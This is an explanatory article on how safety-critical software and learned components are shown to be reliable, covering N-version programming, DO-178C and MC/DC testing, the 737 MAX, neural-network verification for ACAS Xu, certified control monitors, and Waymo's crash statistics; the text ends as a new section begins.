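Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing three copies of a component and using the majority output. N-version programming applies the same idea to software, with separate teams each writing a version of the program from the same specification. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on three inputs in a trillion. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million rate with 3 million inputs per version, which takes about five weeks at one input per second.

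The calculation assumes that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

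Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed together. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which causes errors when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

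Independently written versions of a program can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of those, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were statistically independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall.

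Some supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment used student programmers and a single problem, and its programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Other experiments, which Littlewood and Strigini summarise, found that extra versions do improve reliability, but by much less than they would if the versions failed independently.

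A larger experiment could not justify the calculation. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can therefore reveal that versions fail together too often, but can't establish enough independence for an airliner.

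Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply. Comparing these versions is useful for finding disagreements, but versions from one model may well contain the same errors, much as the students' versions did.

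### What certification does instead

When nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate, an authority can require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety analysis may never assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. Other safety equipment has to provide the rest of the protection.

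Aviation authorities kept the strict target for the aircraft but judge its software mainly by how its developers worked. The current standard, DO-178C, was issued in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. It sets no failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini found much the same statement in earlier editions. In their paraphrase, the authorities require a very low failure probability but, because nobody can prove it, adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification".

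Engineers start with the aircraft as a whole, listing the ways each function could fail and classifying the effects. The worst effect a program could contribute to determines its level, which sets how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
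| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Some objectives concern the requirements, such as whether they are accurate and consistent. Others concern the design, code, tests or records. At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

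Traceability links each requirement for the aircraft to more detailed software requirements, and links those to the lines of code that implement them and the tests that check them. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that lack tests and code that no requirement calls for. Testers write tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would repeat the programmer's mistakes.

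Coverage analysis then shows which parts of the code the tests missed. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the panels called ground spoilers, which rise from the wings after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. Suppose they may rise only if the wheels carry weight (*A*) or are spinning (*B*), and the throttles are at idle (*C*). The decision is "(*A* or *B*) and *C*". It has eight possible combinations of inputs, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

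| Test | *A*: weight on wheels | *B*: wheels spinning | *C*: throttles idle | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Between tests 1 and 2, only *A* changes, and so does the result. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for *B*, and tests 1 and 4 for *C*. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the rule for level B, since they produce both outcomes of the decision, but they would not reveal the error if the programmer had forgotten the throttles, whereas test 4 would. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 independent conditions has more than a million combinations, but MC/DC can require as few as 21 tests.

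Even full MC/DC can miss errors. If a programmer wrote "exactly one of *A* and *B*" instead of "*A* or *B*", the program would pass all four tests, but the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing, when the wheels both carry weight and spin. A tester working from the requirement would probably include an ordinary landing, so coverage supplements such tests but cannot replace them. If the requirement were wrong because the spoilers should wait for both *A* and *B*, the program could still pass every test and trace correctly to the requirement.

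### What the evidence costs

Published figures for the cost of this work are few and weak. *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, a NASA overview by Brat, states that verification and validation drive 75% of the cost of developing aircraft software, and attributes this mainly to the testing required by DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C. If the other 25% is the cost of building, verification and validation cost three times as much as building. But Brat gives no data or source for the 75%, and "drive" leaves unclear what it includes. He also writes that developers introduce 80–90% of faults before testing begins but catch 96% of them during testing. Some of the money therefore goes on redesigning and rewriting code, which could count as building.

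Philippe (2011), in *Verification, Validation, and Certification of Aerospace Control Systems*, breaks down the development cost of safety-critical flight control systems. Testing accounts for 34%, software 20%, hardware 17%, control laws (the rules that turn measurements into commands) 9%, and everything else 20%. Testing therefore costs about 1.2 times as much as software and control laws together, and about half as much as all the other categories combined. Philippe does not explain how the breakdown was compiled. The paper attributes a related total to the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, so the breakdown may describe military aircraft better than airliners.

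Estimates of cost per line are also uncertain. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) repeats an estimate that NASA's flight software costs more than $1,000 per line, against $10 to $50 for conventional software. The NASA figure is well above the $362 per line for building and proving seL4. The estimate is second-hand, covers building as well as checking, and is not for airliner software.

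If "costs more" refers to money spent, these figures suggest that certifying the software costs between half and three times as much as building it, compared with 9 times for the first seL4 proof. The ratio is this low because the authorities do not ask for statistical evidence of the failure rate. If "costs more" refers to the cost of being confident in that rate, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without failure, which no manufacturer could pay for.

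### The Boeing 737 MAX

The process depends on classifying hazards at the start, and Boeing misjudged one on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

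Boeing had classified unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The usual target for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times looser than the target for a catastrophic one. The classification also allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor, which would not be allowed if the sensor's failure could lead to a catastrophe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a false sensor reading together with the cockpit alarms it would set off. During development, Boeing had also increased the movement that MCAS could command in one activation about fourfold without changing the classification.

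The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the review on its behalf. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

The software met its requirements. In the terms used for the delivery robot, it passed verification but failed validation, so more coverage testing would not have helped. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time they show a steep angle. These changes were small, but the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and in January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the failure at more than $18 billion. On Congress's instruction, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced guidance from 1988, emphasises that manufacturers must document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond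 to them.

### The case for the system

In 1993, Butler and Finelli warned that without a major change in methods, disasters caused by computers were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". The authorities kept the same basic approach to airliner software, and flying became safer. The airline association IATA counted 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2024, from all causes. Most flights last longer than an hour, so the rate per hour was lower still, and well below the four accidents per million hours of the 1970s, although aircraft now carry far more software. Before the Boeing 737 MAX, specialists knew of no fatal airliner accident in which flight software had departed from its requirements.

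This record is the best argument for DO-178C, and it is compatible with the statistical objection. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the makers of very reliable software could not know they had achieved it until the software had spent a great deal of time in service, not that such software was impossible. Even long service provides limited evidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. If one of its systems never failed catastrophically in all that time, the formula would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 3 in 100 million hours, which is still 30 times the target. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the statistical evidence also stops being valid as soon as anyone changes the code.

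The record also does not show how much of the credit belongs to the standard, because airliners also have trained pilots, backup equipment and designs that change slowly from one model to the next. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 runs a second, simpler flight controller that uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within proven limits. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, after 20 years, there was still little hard evidence that the recommended practices made software more reliable. Without that evidence, regulators cannot tell which of the 71 objectives they could drop to save money, or which they would need to keep for an aircraft without a pilot. Neural networks need separate standards in any case, because nobody can trace them line by line to a requirement.

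## The ACAS Xu neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions

If a neural network is small enough, a computer can prove statements about how it behaves on every possible input. Researchers developed some of the methods for these proofs on ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone when to turn to avoid another aircraft, and they still use it as a test case.

### From a table to 45 networks

A computer generated the ACAS Xu rule for turning. Engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, and the computer calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means the drone can keep its course, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. Seven quantities describe the situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer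 safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.

The scores filled a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out to 120 million situations, which still took up more than 2 gigabytes. A modern computer can easily hold that much, but Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. They wanted a version under 120 megabytes that would run on older, approved hardware. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations. A neural network trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 megabytes, but nobody knew how to certify that kind of software.

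A network trained with the usual measure of error matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the two best advisories often have almost equal scores. Using a measure that penalised changes in their order raised this to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network still did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out the jumps between the table's entries.

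A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces a score for each of the five advisories, with the lowest score marking the best one.

### What a ReLU network computes

Each of the 45 networks has 300 units arranged in six layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant together. If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and passes the total to the next layer; otherwise it is "off" and passes on zero. Engineers call this kind of unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

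A network with two such units and one input *x*, between 0 and 4, is small enough to verify by hand. The first unit computes max(0, *x* − 1), the second computes max(0, 3 − *x*), and the output *y* is their sum. Suppose that *y* must never fall below 1. Trying *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives outputs of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3, but these tests do not exclude a dip in between. A quick estimate doesn't settle the matter either. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 3, so *y* must lie between 0 and 6, but this range includes values below 1. The estimate is loose because it allows both units to be zero at once, which never happens. Going through the on and off states gives the exact answer:

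| First unit | Second unit | Values of *x* | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 1 | 3 − *x*, so at least 2 |
| On | On | 1 to 3 | Exactly 2 |
| On | Off | 3 to 4 | *x* − 1, so at least 2 |
| Off | Off | None | Cannot occur |

Within each case, the network is a linear formula whose lowest value is easy to find. Checking four cases therefore proves the property for infinitely many inputs. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

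Many combinations are impossible or irrelevant. If the property concerns only values of *x* from 3.5 to 4, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so only one case remains. A solver can therefore check narrow properties much faster than broad ones.

### The proofs of 2017

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that puts off splitting the problem into cases. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first lets units break the on/off rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the units left all the others with only one possible state. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, no existing solver answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

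Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that matter for collision avoidance, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
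| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| If the aircraft are well separated in height, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
| If they are well separated in height and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

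The queries that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Unlike the seL4 proof, the solver did not require anyone to find invariants by hand, so using it took comparatively little human labour. Katz and colleagues do not report how much labour it took to build the solver or the networks, so a cost ratio cannot be calculated.

The two false properties had different causes. The solver found a situation in which one network contradicted the table after a "weak left" advisory, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. The 35 failures of the other property were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The specification was at fault in these cases, which a solver cannot judge.

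Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks, which means deciding whether any input breaks a given property, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is easy, since one only has to run the network. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would provide a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

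The proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle into a network. The puzzle has many switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch *a*, *b* or *c* is on", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, a ReLU can test this condition by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)). The result is 1 if at least one switch is on and 0 if none is. The results for all the conditions add up to the number of conditions only if the setting satisfies every one. A solver that could quickly decide, for any network, whether it can reach a given output could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

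NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. The NP-complete problem is finding a violation, and when none exists, there may be no short proof of that.

### Faster solvers and larger networks

Researchers have compared their solvers in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition still includes 186 queries about ACAS Xu. Some originally took days to solve, but solvers now have a limit of 116 seconds for each.

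The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It calculates a range for the output, as in the "0 to 6" estimate above, but runs on a graphics processor and tightens the range step by step. It splits the problem into cases only where the range is still too wide.

The 94% is flattering because almost a third of the queries concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 queries, some of which allow a change to just one pixel. The competition also includes image-recognising transformers, a type of network that language models use too. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make them verifiable, and these reduced networks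 label only about 60% of images correctly.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this reduces their accuracy. One image classifier in the competition labels 85% of its test images correctly. For 60% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For another 14%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, labels 58% of images correctly, and the solver proved robustness for 35%.

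Building a solver has become much cheaper. Two researchers entered a competition with Vibecheck, a solver created over two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and it came second with 3,108 answers. But people also have to be able to trust a solver's answers, and eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-place tool gave 94, and Vibecheck gave none.

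When a tool reports a violation, the organisers can check it by running the network on the input the tool found. When a tool reports that no violation exists, the organisers do not yet require a proof that an independent program could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Rounding errors add to the problem because solvers model networks with exact numbers, while computers run them with rounded ones. An unchecked report that no violation exists is therefore weaker evidence than the seL4 proof, in which a separate program checked every step.

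### From a proved property to a safe aircraft

Even a correct proof may establish little about safety. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. In the cases the proof covers, both aircraft fly faster than 950 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out one bad advisory, but by then the drone's safety depends on earlier advisories.

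To prove that the drone avoids collisions, someone would have to analyze the whole encounter. Each advisory changes the drone's course, which changes the inputs a moment later. The advisory also affects which of the 45 networks the system uses next. The proof would need assumptions about how quickly the drone turns, what the other aircraft does and how wrong the sensors can be. Katz and colleagues left this proof to later work.

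Some of the competition's queries include this feedback, but only for small systems. In one set, a network controls a simplified quadcopter that moves in two dimensions, and a second network, trained to imitate the quadcopter's motion, replaces the physics. Any proof therefore applies to the imitated motion, and engineers would still have to show how closely the real machine matches it.

ACAS Xu is also unusually easy to specify. Its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can express "straight ahead" as a range of angles, and the original table supplies the correct advisories. Nobody can write a similar rule for which images contain a pedestrian. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no concise statement of what the output should be for each input. A solver therefore has no specification to verify such a network against.

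Researchers often prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its label. One set of queries covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre on an indoor robot. Such robustness is useful, but it does not show that the original label was right or that the network would recognise the same object from across the room.

Another approach is to replace the camera with a network that generates the view from a given position. The competition applies this to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Engineers can then state properties in terms of the aircraft's position and heading, but the proof covers only the views that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at dusk.

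### A small monitor in place of a large proof

Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the network by adding a run-time monitor. In Simplex, an established design, a simple controller takes over from a complex one when the machine is about to enter a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. This works if the monitor has reliable information about the machine's surroundings. In a driverless car, that information comes from perception, which Jackson and colleagues consider more complicated and error-prone than control.

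They list three requirements for a monitor: it must be simple enough to verify, it must not intervene needlessly, and it must prevent accidents in a wide range of normal conditions. Snow makes these requirements conflict. Suppose a car detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. A monitor that brakes at any nearby reflection will stop for snowflakes, but one that brakes only when objects block a tenth of the beams may miss a motorcycle. A filter that tells snow from solid objects would solve this, but the monitor would then need its own advanced perception and be no easier to verify than the system it guards.

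Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, makes the complex controller supply the evidence:

1. The lidar unit signs its readings digitally, so no other part of the system can forge them.
2. The main controller removes the readings that it attributes to snow and decides to drive on.
3. It sends the monitor this proposed action with a selection of the signed readings. Jackson and colleagues call the package a certificate, although no authority issues it.
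4. The monitor checks that every reading is at least a stopping distance away, that the readings span the lane from side to side and top to bottom, and that no gap between them exceeds a set limit.
5. If the evidence passes, the car drives on. If not, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

Each reading shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The controller can leave readings out but cannot invent any. Suppose the largest permitted gap is 10 centimetres and a box 30 centimetres wide and tall lies in the road. If the controller mistakes the box for snow and drops those readings, it leaves a gap of about 30 centimetres, and the monitor rejects the evidence.

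Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti. When they altered the controller to ignore thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the controller's evidence. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and they proved it correct by hand. The controller has 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many, but all but 98 are in two general-purpose libraries. The comparison is fair because verifying the controller would include verifying those libraries. However, the difference might have been much smaller for a controller built without them.

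The proof also has limits. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. It relies on the lidar and brakes working, and on a separate method for finding the lane, which Jackson and colleagues had not yet verified. A fault in the controller can also cause needless braking, which is dangerous on a motorway.

Certified control also requires evidence that is easier to check than to find. A controller made of a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not provide such evidence. ACAS Xu presents a related difficulty because a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, and both turning and flying straight may be dangerous. A monitor would have to predict where each manoeuvre leads, which is much of the work the network does.

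### Rules for learned components

Aviation authorities have begun to develop separate rules for machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The ACAS Xu networks would be of the first, simpler kind, because their parameters stay fixed in flight. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on its first detailed guidance for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a development standard for learned components, which would complement DO-178C.

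In 2023 the avionics company Collins Aerospace and EASA published a report on formal methods for machine learning. Collins has also supplied the competition with three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part. Some queries check whether small errors in the sensor readings leave the estimate almost unchanged, others check whether it moves in the right direction when a reading rises or falls, and a third group checks whether it stays within an expected range. A network could pass all of these checks and still give poor estimates, but a reviewer can at least trace each query to a requirement.

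In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) argue that a single yes-or-no certification decision does not suit machines whose surroundings nobody can fully specify. They want authorities to approve particular uses in particular settings and revise those approvals as evidence accumulates, much as the US Food and Drug Administration first allows a new drug only for limited uses. Testing would start in the laboratory, continue in real surroundings where engineers seek out difficult situations, and end with monitored use by ordinary customers.

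One example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio link, and might come down on a delivery robot. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so an authority might approve the drone for a suburb but not for a city centre. Its designers could then reserve rooftops as landing sites and apply again. Approving one setting at a time would let some drones into service sooner, but each new setting would need evidence of how often the link fails there and what happens when it does.

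## Waymo's driverless taxis and the miles needed to show they are safe

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service in one city and added others as its record grew, much as Bakirtzis and colleagues recommend for autonomous systems in general. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to compare them with human drivers on injuries, but the cars drove most of those miles years after the service opened to the public.

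### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The formula for failure-free testing works for miles as well as for hours, so at 95% confidence the required distance without a death is three divided by the death rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

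This distance is a minimum, because it is enough only if nobody dies. At the human rate, an average of three people would die over those miles, so cars as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing them without a death. Cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Suppose the cars are 20% safer than people. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would average 3 deaths and the cars 2.4. But the number of deaths varies by chance, typically by about its own square root, which here is 1.5, more than twice the difference of 0.6. The difference grows in proportion to the miles driven, while the chance variation grows only with their square root. After 11 billion miles, the averages are 124 and 99, and the typical variation is 10. The test would then have an 80% chance of showing,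 at 95% confidence, that the cars are safer. The same hundred cars would need 518 years to drive that far. If they were only 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they require fewer miles:

| What the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
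| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the cars are 20% safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before release to prove their cars safe and would also need other kinds of evidence.

### Waymo's record

Most comparisons between Waymo's cars and human drivers come from the company's own researchers. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those causing injury were 96% rarer (95%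 confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, which cover almost five times as many miles:

| Crashes in which someone suffered any injury, and so on | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |
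| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the last column are rough estimates based on crash counts inferred from Waymo's figures, and they don't account for uncertainty in the human rates. The interval for the most serious crashes is the widest because Waymo had only about three of them, while average drivers would have had 58.

An independent study found a smaller reduction in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The institute therefore read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would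 have reported. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, and Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the districts where its taxis drive.

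### Choosing the human drivers

That adjustment is one of several decisions that can change the result. Another is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's record counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human figure must count vehicles too. US police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and comparing Waymo with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

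Crash rates also vary by location. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who all work for Waymo, found in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that freeway crashes with injuries were nearly 3.5 times as common per mile in Atlanta as in Phoenix. Waymo therefore takes its benchmarks from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where it drives most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, although this national estimate may not fit each city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those two comparisons slightly against its cars.

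Critics object that the average driver is too easy to beat. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that such "model" drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. If that also holds for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.5 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 73% below it.

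Better safety equipment in newer cars could also account for part of the gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims were 92% less frequent than for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for drivers of the latest cars. These are liability claims for harm to others, so they also give some indication of fault, which Waymo's crash figures do not measure.

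Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. Waymo's adjustment for district only partly corrects for this, since a district contains both fast and slow roads.

Although lidar and radar do not need daylight, Waymo's cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark, probably because taxis operate late at night. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. People driving at the same times and places as Waymo's taxis would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. After correcting for this, the researchers found that over 127 million miles Waymo's taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers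 (77–88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78–100%).

Another objection is that the taxis sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports this reply. Remote employees can also advise the cars in confusing situations, so the safety record reflects their help as well as the software, and would not necessarily apply to the same software with less help.

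### What the miles say about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistical test. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles required by a test that allows no deaths, and Waymo's record is not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper report from Arizona, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off. Waymo's method counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault.

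Showing that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers takes 275 million miles if nobody dies, 435 million with one death and 578 million with two. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could pass 578 million around the end of 2027 if nobody else dies. These figures are only a rough guide, because the national rate counts people killed on all kinds of road, whereas Waymo counts its own cars in fatal crashes on city streets.

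Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their reduction in fatal crashes may be different. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues warn that results for mild crashes may not predict results for severe ones, because a larger share of fatal crashes involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or two vehicles travelling in opposite directions. Waymo does very well on most of these. Its cars had no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 54, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But they had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, and that difference could easily be chance.

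### How Waymo could start without the miles

When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it had none of this evidence and relied on several weaker kinds.

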